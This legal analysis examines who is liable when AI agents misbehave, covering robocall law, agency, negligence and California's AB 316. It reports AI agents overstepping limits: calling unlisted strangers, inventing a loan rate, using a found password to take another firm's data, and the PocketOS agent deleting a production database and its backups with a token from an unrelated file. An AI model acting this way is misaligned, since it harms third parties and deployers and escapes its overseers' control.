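In *Lowry v. OpenAI*, Virginia consumer William Lowry sued OpenAI and Twilio over marketing texts from a business called Fresh Start Group. Fresh Start got its phone numbers from Twilio, according to TCPAWorld's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS*. Lowry argues that OpenAI is directly liable for a customer's texts. The proposed class includes everyone in the United States who was on the do-not-call registry and received a marketing message generated on an OpenAI platform, if OpenAI itself lacked their consent.

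TCPAWorld thinks no court would approve such a broad class, but claimants have an obvious reason to seek one. OpenAI's models generate the responses on about 80 million of the calls Retell handles in a month. If just 1% of those were unlawful outbound calls, damages at $500 each would come to $400 million a month from Retell's calls alone. Suing the businesses behind the calls one at a time would be far slower.

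Lowry has a hard case on the merits. Fresh Start was presumably the seller and, going by TCPAWorld's account, OpenAI did not choose the recipients or decide when to text them. If OpenAI only generated the wording, it did less than TextMe, which also sent the messages. TCPAWorld suggests the suit might have a chance if Lowry can show that OpenAI "knew or should have known" of endless violations. That standard is easier to meet than the FCC's factor, which concerns a platform that *knowingly* allowed unlawful use. The claim could also fail earlier, if the court agrees with the Seventh Circuit that texts are not calls in do-not-call suits.

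Twilio is more directly involved in sending messages. TCPAWorld's *Platform Providers* archive includes a 2019 report that Twilio might be directly liable for its clients' texts, and another that a court found a supplier of virtual callback numbers potentially liable. Claimants also sue messaging companies alongside their customers. A man in Arizona sued both a convenience store chain and its mobile marketing company over 350 texts, according to Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026).

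*Lamb v. Mortgage One* is a more conventional suit and much closer to the invented lender's situation. The complaint, filed in Michigan on February 24, 2026, accuses Mortgage One Funding of cold-calling people's cellphones in an artificial voice to sell refinancing. It alleges that either the company or its telemarketers made the calls, according to Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls*. The complaint states that total damages could exceed $5 million. At $500 per call, 10,000 calls would reach that amount.

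It makes sense for the claimants to plead both possibilities together, because someone who answers such a call hears the lender's name, if anything, and can't see whose software dialled. If the lender ran the campaign itself, *Saunders* suggests it was the caller. If a telemarketer ran it, the claimants will need to rely on vicarious liability. Either way, the defendant stood to profit from the loans, and the claimants don't need to prove anything about the model.

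Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on who made the calls or texts. *Lamb* looks much more likely to succeed, if the claimants can show that the calls happened as alleged.

### Helping a caller while knowing of its violations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a telemarketing rule that can apply to a company without settling whether that company made the call. The rule forbids anyone to give "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the seller or telemarketer is breaking certain parts of the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) contains the current wording. The ban on assisting dates back to the original rule, announced in August 1995 (FTC, 1995).

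The FTC has acted against companies far removed from the caller. Gryphon Networks (2020), a compliance vendor, reported that the FTC sent warning letters to 19 internet-phone providers in January 2020. In a case it settled two years later, the FTC (2022) charged defendants with assisting and facilitating recorded telemarketing calls.

Act A could violate the underlying rule, which also bars telemarketers from calling people who have told the seller to stop. Act B could too, because the rule prohibits misrepresenting what is for sale. To hold the model provider liable, the FTC would then have to prove two more things.

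The help must be substantial. Supplying a model that generates everything the agent says would seem to qualify, though the model provider would answer that it supplies the same general service to thousands of lawful businesses. Being far from the dialling would not protect the model provider either, since an internet-phone provider also sells a general service.

The main obstacle is proving what the provider knew. The rule refers to a particular seller or telemarketer that is breaking the law, so it is probably not enough for a provider to know that some fraction of its customers must be doing so. The FTC would need evidence tied to the account, such as complaints that name the lender, or a monitoring system that repeatedly flagged its calls and a manager who told staff to stop opening the flags. The phrase "consciously avoids knowing" seems designed to cover the last example. The case is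 less clear for a provider that has promised business customers not to store their conversations, because it has made itself unable to see violations but may have done so to protect the customers' privacy.

The rule does little about the first month of unforeseen conduct, when nobody knew about it. It matters once reports arrive and the provider keeps serving the account unchanged. The vendor would reach that point sooner than the provider, because it holds the call logs and is more likely to get the complaints.

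Ordinary call recipients can rarely enforce the rule themselves. The Telemarketing Act, which authorizes it, lets private individuals sue only if their actual damages exceed $50,000, and two unwanted calls don't cause losses that large.

### When the agent picks its own numbers

In Act C, the agent phones people who were never on the list, which complicates the factor that has mattered most so far. The table compares Act C with the earlier examples.

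| Example | Who or what selected the recipients | Source of the words | Likely caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouMail | The user | Mostly the user | The user |
| TextMe | The user | TextMe | The user |
| Glide, as alleged | Glide's app | Glide | Glide |
| *Saunders* | The debt collector | The debt collector | The debt collector |
| Act A | The lender | The model, following the lender's instructions | The lender |
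| Act C | The agent | The model, following the lender's instructions | Disputed |

A stranger suing the vendor or the model provider would start with Glide. The FCC treated Glide as the caller because its software selected the recipients with little or no control by the user. The lender in act C also had no say in which strangers the agent phoned. The selection came from the model's output, and the vendor's software carried it out. If the lender is ordinarily a caller because it chose the numbers, it is less of one when it did not, and responsibility should shift toward the companies whose technology chose them. Otherwise a company could give its software more and more discretion over whom to call without ever becoming the caller. Subsection (b) does not require intent, so it does not matter that nobody at those companies meant this to happen.

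The model provider has a good argument that its position differs from that of Glide, whose staff had presumably decided that the app would text every contact and whose texts advertised Glide itself. Nobody at the model provider decided to phone anyone or connected the model to a dialling tool, and the calls advertised the lender's loans. On the FCC's 2013 reasoning, the provider merely had some role in the chain of causes.

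The statute's history supports this reply and weakens the lender's position. In 1991 Congress was concerned about machines that dialled random or sequential numbers. No human selected the people those machines called, yet the law plainly treats the business running such a machine, not the manufacturer, as the caller. A lender that gives an agent a sales goal and the ability to dial is in much the same position. The lender can object that this agent, unlike a random dialer, acted unexpectedly, but that is an argument about fault, which is mostly irrelevant under subsection (b).

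The vendor is more exposed than the model provider because its software took the physical steps to place the calls. The degree of exposure depends on how the strangers' numbers reached the dialer. If the agent added them to the lender's contact list and the lender's scheduled campaign called them the next morning, the lender's own process placed the calls, and act C looks like *Saunders* with a corrupted list. If the vendor shipped a tool that dials any number the model supplies, left it on by default and never checked those numbers against the customer's list, the vendor resembles Glide. The vendor could reply that it only executed a request, but the request came from a model running inside its own product. A claimant might also cite the FCC's 2015 refusal to let two companies avoid the autodialer rules by having one store the numbers and the other send the texts. That decision concerned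 what counts as an autodialer, not who counts as the caller, so it helps only by analogy.

Act C probably leaves the lender as a caller, gives the strangers a serious claim against the vendor, and brings the model provider only slightly closer to counting as a caller. The provider's position would change if it sold the calling product itself, because it would then also be the vendor. It would also change if the provider learned that agents on this account were phoning strangers and did nothing, because it could no longer say that the next month's calls were unexpected.

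## When a business answers for its vendor and its software

Even if a court decides that only the vendor made the calls to strangers in act C, the lender may still be liable for them. The calls advertised its loans, and agency law often makes a business liable for what others do on its behalf. In agency law, an agent is a human or company that agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. An "AI agent" may not be an agent in this sense, which matters most for act B, the invented interest rate.

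### How a seller becomes liable for a telemarketer

The FCC applied agency law to sellers in its 2013 ruling on the DISH Network calls. According to Ropes & Gray's *FCC Rules Sellers May Be Vicariously Liable for Third Party Telemarketers Violations* (2013), the FCC accepted formal agency, apparent authority and ratification as grounds for vicarious liability.

In a formal agency, the seller has agreed that the telemarketer will act on the seller's behalf and subject to its control. The seller is then liable for calls within the telemarketer's actual authority, which covers whatever the telemarketer reasonably believes the seller wants done. The vendor clearly has authority to call people on the lender's list, but not strangers if the lender told it to call only the list. If the lender had said something like "find more prospects", though, the strangers could argue that the lender had authorized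 act C.

Apparent authority depends on what the seller has led the consumer to believe. The FCC's examples include a seller that lets a telemarketer see its prices and customer records, use its trade name or work from a script the seller has approved. The lender did most of these things when it set up its agent. The D.C. Circuit later held that the FCC's examples do not bind courts, according to Kelley Drye's *DC Circuit Court holds that FCC Guidance on Agency Law*. Courts can still find them persuasive, and the National Law Review noted in 2022 that almost nobody else had offered any. But apparent authority fits a claim about a misquoted rate better than one about an unwanted call, because a person who hangs up has not relied on anything.

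Ratification means the seller later accepts something it had not authorized. Squire Patton Boggs (2013) quotes the FCC's example of a seller that is "aware of ongoing conduct encompassing numerous acts" by the telemarketer and fails to end the relationship. Keeping the proceeds can also count as ratification. In *Aguilar v. Liberty Bankers Life Insurance*, the plaintiff bought a policy from an insurer to prove that telemarketers had been calling on its behalf. The insurer returned the money, and in July 2026 a federal court in Texas rejected all three grounds and dismissed the case, according to TCPAWorld's *Refunded and Dismissed* (2026).

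The lender would find it harder to undo a sale. Any strangers in act C who took out loans may have spent the money and want to keep the loan. Stopping the agent as soon as the first complaints arrive is probably safer, since a seller cannot ratify conduct it does not know about.

This part of the FCC's ruling should survive *McLaughlin*. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court saw no reason to question vicarious liability under the TCPA, and courts generally assume that Congress writes statutes with ordinary agency rules in mind.

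### Proving who hired whom

Evidence is often the harder problem for claimants. Ortega, whose number had been on the do-not-call registry since 2012, received several calls in April 2025 from people selling solar products. Asking them to stop did not work, so Ortega feigned interest to find out who was calling. The telemarketer gave a fake business name and the address of a nonexistent website. The next day a man called, said he was from a company called Powur, and said the earlier calls had come from Powur's "marketing team".

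Ortega sued Powur without a lawyer. A federal court in Texas dismissed the claims in March 2026 because Ortega had not plausibly alleged that the unidentified telemarketers were Powur's agents, according to Faegre Drinker's *W.D. Texas Dismisses TCPA Claims at Pleading Stage* (2026). Courts more often examine that question after the two sides have exchanged evidence. As a general rule, people cannot create authority for themselves by claiming to have it, so a claimant needs something that the principal said or did. The result still looks harsh, given what the man on the phone said.

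The person called fared better in *Weaver v. Urban Solar*. Weaver, who was also on the registry, received two calls in August 2024. Urban Solar had allegedly hired Core Home Security to find sales leads within set parameters, and Core Home Security had hired a third company, Elhaan, to place the calls. In March 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the damages claims proceed, according to the National Law Review's *Florida Is Calling* (2026). At that stage, Weaver only had to describe a chain of companies in which the calls were made at Urban Solar's direction. The judge did not have to decide whether the companies were formally agents or independent contractors until Weaver had seen the evidence.

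Neither court decided whether the seller was liable. It helped Weaver to be able to name each company and describe what it did, whereas Ortega had only a false name and one remark on the phone. Someone called by the lender's agent should be in a better position than Ortega if the agent identifies the lender at the start of the call, as the FCC's rules require. It is also easy to prove that the lender directed the campaign, because it uploaded the list and wrote the instructions.

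### Whether a program can be an agent

The supposed agent in all of these cases was a person or a company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law that courts often follow, takes the position that a computer program cannot be an agent. It treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected.

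US electronic-transactions law reaches much the same result, although it calls the software an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without human review. Such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if no one at the business knew about the contract or looked at its terms. The official commentary describes the program as a tool of the business that uses it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made through electronic agents, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

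These rules date from a time when a business typically set every price on its website and the software took the orders. They work less well when a program makes up a price. They also leave some doubt about who "uses" a program that several companies operate together. The lender is the obvious candidate for a promise made in its name, but the answer is less obvious for the stolen password in act D.

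*The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, starts from the problem that many legal rules depend on intent, which AI programs lack. It argues that the law should therefore hold AI to objective standards of conduct, and that the people and companies behind a program should be responsible for meeting them. On this view, a business should not owe the public less care because it has replaced an employee with software. In act A, if any competent human telemarketer would have recognized a refusal, the lender could not use its software's failure to do so as a defense.

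The security technologist Bruce Schneier similarly argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he says, a company could replace its writers, lawyers or doctors with software that is cheaper and also frees it from liability for mistakes.

### What turns on the choice

An employer is vicariously liable only for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. If a loan salesperson breaks into an office to settle a private grudge, the employer can argue that the break-in had nothing to do with the job. Under the Restatement, an act falls outside the job if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not mean to serve the employer in any way.

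The user of a tool usually cannot argue this, because a tool has no private business to pursue. Even if a court compared the lender's agent to an employee, the argument would be weak for act D, because the agent took the contact data while pursuing the sales goal the lender had given it.

But calling the program a tool does not always help the victim. An employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness even if it hired, trained and supervised that employee perfectly. Unless strict liability applies, someone whose tool malfunctions is normally liable for the damage only if they were careless. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning may owe nothing. So for act D, the lender could accept that the agent was its tool and argue that it had used the tool with care.

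| | If the program is like an employee | If the program is a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Act B, the invented rate | The lender can dispute the program's authority to promise it | The promise is the lender's own statement |
| Act D, the stolen data | The lender is liable despite its own care, if the act was within the job and would be wrongful for a human | The other firm must usually prove that the lender was careless |

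Generally, then, a borrower would prefer the tool theory, and the firm in act D would prefer the employee theory. Ayres and Balkin's proposal would narrow the difference between the two theories, because it would measure the lender's care against that of a reasonable person doing the same work.

### Wrong refund advice and false search summaries

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* recounts that the chatbot said a passenger could book at full price and claim the discount later. The advice was wrong, and Air Canada refused the refund.

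British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the site over another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

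The tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not decide that the chatbot was an agent or that its promise was a contract. A company with better evidence of testing might have done better. The decision does not bind other courts, even in Canada, but another defendant would be taking a risk by repeating the "separate legal entity" argument.

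A German court went further in 2026, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Two publishing companies complained that a search for a company name together with the German word for "scam" had produced a summary linking them to subscription traps and other dubious practices. They said the AI had confused them with unrelated businesses. According to LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court's judgment, Google's autocomplete suggested that search to people who typed in the company name.

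Google replied that it only displayed third parties' information automatically, so it could be liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. German courts had long treated ordinary search results that way. But on May 28, the Munich court held Google directly liable and ordered it to stop making most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The court regarded the summaries as Google's own statements. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the AI had written a new account with claims found in none of the pages it cited. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so it had to answer for the output. The court also reasoned that courts had been lenient with search engines because nobody could use the internet without them, but that people can manage without summaries. Google also could not rely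 on users to check the sources. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court was also concerned that treating summaries like search results would leave victims with no legal remedy, since there would be no third-party author to sue.

Google says its summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno cites three other German rulings, from courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, that support the same conclusion. The losing side in the Hamm case can appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter.

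Two features of the Munich case limit what it means for the lender. First, the publishers wanted an injunction, which does not require fault under German law, so the court never had to decide whether Google had been careless. A borrower seeking damages would face different rules. Second, Google was both the deployer and the model provider. Vetrugno reads the principle broadly enough to cover any company that places a generative system between itself and the public, which would include the lender. But the court also relied on Google's control of the algorithms, which the lender lacks.

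### A vendor as its customers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, different companies held the roles that Google combined. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screened applicants through Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

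The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. The alleged agent was Workday itself, not its software. The plaintiff, Mobley, alleged that Workday's tools took part in deciding who advanced rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 and an email service that delivers a rejection. The suppliers of those products are not agents because the products take no part in the decision.

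Lin had also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It appeared to Lin that, without agency liability, nobody would be liable. As in Munich, that prospect weighed heavily with the court.

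Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because no facts suggested that Workday meant to discriminate. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent. Workday can therefore be liable for a bias in its software that it didn't foresee.

The case is continuing, and no court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. A June 2026 order confirmed that under California law Workday would be liable for its own conduct as an agent, regardless of whether its customers are liable, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown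 and Underwood, 2026). *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, and that the parties were still exchanging evidence.

Treating Workday as an agent raises a problem, because an agent is supposed to act under the principal's control. Employers cannot see how Workday's software reaches its decisions, and Lin noted that they did not tightly control the tools. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that the principal needs only a right of control and need not use it. Employers can switch off features, audit the results, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract. The right to cancel is not enough, since any customer can cancel a contract and that does not make every supplier an agent. A better sign of agency, which Chang also takes from the Restatement, is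 the principal's right to keep giving instructions as the work proceeds. The lender has that right, because it can rewrite the agent's prompt at any time.

If courts applied Lin's distinction to calling products, the telephone carrier would resemble the email service and the vendor would resemble Workday, at least where its software decides what counts as a refusal. But *Mobley* depends on the words "any agent" in the discrimination statutes, and the TCPA's calling bans have no equivalent. Under the TCPA, agency mostly works in the other direction, making the seller liable for the telemarketer's calls. *Mobley* therefore helps the people in acts A and C mainly as evidence that a vendor whose software makes decisions is more than a toolmaker.

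### When the invented rate binds the lender

For act B, suppose the agent tells a borrower that the lender will provide $10,000 over five years at 7%, when the lender's real rate is 12%. The borrower would repay about $11,881 in total at 7% and $13,347 at 12%, so the promise is worth $1,466.

If the 7% came from an old rate sheet in the prompt, the lender has little basis for disputing it. The agent quoted the rate the lender had supplied, and a human salesperson working from the same sheet would have had actual authority to quote it.

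If the model invented the rate, the lender would argue that it never authorized 7%. A court that sees the agent as a tool would probably find this irrelevant, because it would treat the quote as the lender's own statement and ask how a reasonable borrower would understand it. A court that compares the agent to a salesperson would ask whether it had apparent authority. The lender had the agent phone people in its name to sell loans, quoting rates is an ordinary part of that job, and 7% would not make most borrowers suspicious. Either way, the lender's private instructions are unlikely to protect it from liability.

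The borrower's own knowledge could release the lender from the deal. Someone who persuades the agent to offer 0% by pretending to be the lender's chief executive has no reasonable belief for a court to protect, and courts generally do not let people take advantage of an offer they know is a mistake. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered mistakes by software after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court examined what the programmer of the winning side's software had known when writing it, and upheld the trades. That method would not work for a model whose output nobody wrote in advance. In act B, however, a human is trying to enforce the deal, so a court can examine what the borrower knew.

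The borrower's bigger difficulty is that a phone call rarely completes a loan. "Rates from 7%, subject to approval" is an invitation to apply rather than an offer. Many states also refuse to enforce certain unwritten lending promises, although some of them exempt consumer loans. Before a consumer loan takes effect, the lender must normally disclose its cost in writing. A borrower who then signs an agreement at 12% will usually be held to it, whatever the agent promised on the phone. The 7% rate is most likely to bind the lender if the agent also sends out loan documents containing the same wrong figure.

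A borrower without a contract at 7% may still have a claim for misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. If the borrower turned down another lender's 9% loan because of the call, and that offer expired before the 12% paperwork arrived, the borrower has lost the difference between 9% and 12%. That is about $892, rather than the $1,466 that the promise was worth. The lender would answer that the borrower saw the true rate before signing, but Moffatt had already bought the ticket when Air Canada corrected the chatbot's advice.

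### Passing the claim up the chain

A human salesperson who promised an unauthorized rate would owe the lender compensation, at least in theory, because agents have a duty to stay within their authority. The lender cannot recover anything from a program. The lender might have a claim against the vendor if the vendor counts as its agent, because an agent must normally work with reasonable care, but the two companies can limit that duty in their contract.

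The model provider is much harder to hold liable. It has usually made no agreement with the lender, and it receives the lender's instructions only as text that the vendor's software sends to the model. Chang excludes companies that merely publish a model for others to run, since nobody has delegated anything to them. A provider that runs the model itself and charges for each use is harder to exclude on that ground, because it performs a continuing service. But it performs that service for the vendor, on the same terms as for thousands of other customers, so it looks like a supplier rather than anyone's salesperson.

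The borrower would not find it much easier to sue the provider. The agent made the promise in the lender's name, and the borrower has probably never heard of the company that trained the model. The Munich court's reasoning could support a claim against the provider based on its control of the algorithms, but Google had also shown the summaries to the public on its own search page.

So the lender's chances of recovering its loss depend mostly on its contract with the vendor, and the vendor's chances depend mostly on its contract with the provider. One borrower's $1,466 would hardly justify a dispute with either company. But if the agent made the same binding promise to 1,000 borrowers before anyone noticed, the lender would lose nearly $1.5 million.

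## Negligence when nobody intended or predicted the conduct

In act D, the lender's agent uses a password it found to take contact data from another firm's computers. Telephone law does not cover that, and agency law helps the firm mainly if a court treats the program like an employee. The firm's other main option is to sue for negligence. The lender, the platform vendor and the model provider can all be liable, regardless of what they agreed with one another, but each only for its own carelessness. The firm has to prove that the company it is suing owed it a duty of care and took less than reasonable care, and that this caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. A court then divides the fault among those responsible.

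### Whether a duty exists

Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person, according to *AB 316 (Krell)*, a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a 2025 bill on AI. The lender would struggle to avoid this broad duty. The law seldom requires anyone to protect strangers from a third person's wrongdoing, but the agent is something the lender chose to run, not a third person.

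That argument is stronger for the model provider, because the lender, a third party, decided to run a sales agent with a web browser. But the lack of a contract with the victim would not protect the provider. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held a carmaker liable for a defective wheel to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. A provider that sells access to its model for use in agents can expect some of those agents to affect outsiders, so it probably owes those outsiders some care in training and testing the model and in what it tells customers about known failures. No court seems to have settled this for agents, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

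The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle than the distance between the parties. Courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover for the customers they had lost. The agent in act D only copied the firm's data, so the firm still has it. The firm would argue that the intrusion interfered with its computers, which are property, and that the cost of securing them again is a cost of repair. Courts disagree about when harm to data counts as property damage, so a claim over copied data is weaker than one over deleted data.

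Act B has the same problem, because the borrower lost only money. But negligent misrepresentation is an established exception to the rule, and it was the basis for the award against Air Canada.

### What counts as reasonable care

A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would in its position. American courts sometimes explain this with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. A precaution is required if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

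*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the vendor could spend $50,000 to build a browser that opens only approved sites. Suppose also that without this restriction, each of the vendor's 400 customers has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an intrusion that costs someone $1 million. The expected loss is $400,000 a year, so the vendor looks careless if it leaves out the restriction.

The lender's share of that risk is only $1,000 a year. This would not justify paying someone $60,000 to watch the agent browse, although that person might also catch acts A, B and C. Switching off a browser that a sales agent doesn't need would be justified, because it costs almost nothing. The numbers are invented, but real cases are likely to follow the same pattern. The vendor can spread the cost of a technical safeguard over all its customers, while the lender's best precautions mostly involve giving the agent less access.

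The formula is harder to apply to the model provider, because a change to the model affects everyone who uses it. A model that never used a password it found in a file would have prevented act D, but would be much less useful to programmers who want an agent to log in to their own systems. A claimant would do better to identify a narrower fault, such as a test the provider skipped or a known failure it kept from its customers.

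Following industry practice is evidence of care, but a company that does so can still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand's court still found the owner at fault, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. AI companies have even fewer settled practices to cite as evidence of care.

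If every company took reasonable care and the agent still broke in, nobody was negligent and the firm bears its own loss. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, questions in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The law leaves victims with their losses after many accidents, but that is harder to justify here because the companies chose to run agents for profit, knowing that some would misbehave, and the firm had no say in that choice.

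### When published failures make misconduct foreseeable

As in other negligence cases, the firm only has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, such as an agent with broad access using credentials nobody had given it.

Several public incidents fit that description by the second half of 2026. In April, a coding agent deleted a company's database using a login token it had found in an unrelated file. By August, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and breached other organizations, according to *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026). In September, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentioned reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behavior by agents. A company whose agent did something similar in late 2026 would have trouble convincing a court that nobody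 could have foreseen it.

Model providers also publish results of their own safety tests, and a provider cannot plausibly deny knowing what is in its own report. Negligence is an objective standard, so a customer that never opened the report can still be at fault if a reasonable company in its place would have read it. It seems fair to expect the vendor to read it, since its business is building agents on these models. That is a lot to expect of a small lender, which can reasonably rely on the vendor to pass on what it needs to know, at least until the national news has reported the same failures.

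The defendants can reasonably reply that laboratories often test models with safeguards removed or in situations designed to provoke bad behavior. Such results show what a model can do, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do it while selling loans. Even a small risk can be foreseeable, though, if the harm is serious. The size of the risk matters more in Hand's formula, where a lower *P* justifies fewer precautions.

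If enough test results are public, almost any misconduct by an agent becomes foreseeable to almost everyone in the supply chain. Foreseeability then no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones, so most of the argument is about what each company did in response to the risk.

Test results give claimants evidence, so a provider may be tempted to test less or publish less. Under US evidence rules, a claimant generally cannot use a company's later repairs to prove that it was careless, partly so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. No general rule protects safety tests in the same way. But publishing also helps the provider. A provider that has clearly told the vendor that the model sometimes uses credentials it was not given can argue that restricting access was then the vendor's job.

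### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants in cases like these from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) created the rule, which applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system that allegedly caused the harm. It therefore covers the model provider, which developed the AI, the lender, which used it, and the vendor, which did at least one of the three.

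The section still allows defendants to present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The state Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify its effect on defenses and evidence, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 316*.

So in act D the lender could not defend itself by arguing that the agent stole the data on its own. It could still argue that a reasonable lender would not have foreseen an intrusion, that the vendor was to blame for the open browser, or that its own mistakes made no difference.

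The distinction is sometimes unclear, because the claim that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do partly restates the forbidden argument that the agent acted autonomously. A judge could probably separate the two by looking at the evidence behind them. Testimony about which risks were known when the lender set up the agent concerns foreseeability. Evidence that the agent chose its own steps shows only that it was autonomous.

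AB 316's ban may matter most for causation. Courts sometimes find that a third person's deliberate, unexpected act breaks the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. A company might want to describe its agent as that third person. AB 316 appears to rule out this argument but still allow other arguments about causation.

Under the law, a claimant still has to prove every part of a negligence claim or find another legal basis for liability. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and says some AI developers had attempted the defense. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while the California Federation of Labor Unions supported it. The law's practical effect could be modest, since the tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected a similar argument without such a statute.

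### The PocketOS deletion

The database deletion of April 2026 shows that several companies can have a chance to prevent the same mistake. PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted PocketOS's data. In the terms used for the lender's case, PocketOS was the deployer, Cursor the platform vendor and Anthropic the model provider.

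The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. The deletion required a token, a kind of password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was created for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deleting live data. A single command wiped the production database and the backups in about nine seconds.

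In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decisions.

| Company | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept the token where the agent could not read it; kept a recent backup somewhere other than Railway |
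| Cursor | Blocked destructive commands until a person approved them |
| Anthropic | Trained the model more reliably to stop and ask when its credentials fail |
| Railway | Limited the token to web domains; asked for confirmation before deleting; stored backups apart from the live data |

Almost any one of these steps would have prevented the deletion or made it easy to reverse. Railway's steps look the least burdensome, and they would also protect customers from human mistakes. Railway had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers, so it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee an agent sending it a bad command. But a court would probably reduce any award to PocketOS because it left a powerful token where the agent could access it.

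Anthropic's responsibility is the hardest to judge. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) stresses that the agent went ahead instead of stopping and asking a human to step in. But one bad decision does not show that Anthropic was careless, since any model will sometimes make one. PocketOS would need evidence that the model acted this way unusually often, or that Anthropic knew of the tendency and did too little about it.

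When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession, but the model generated the list after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The list does suggest that written rules are a poor substitute for technical limits. A company that protects its live data only by instructing the model is relying on instructions that models are known to sometimes disregard.

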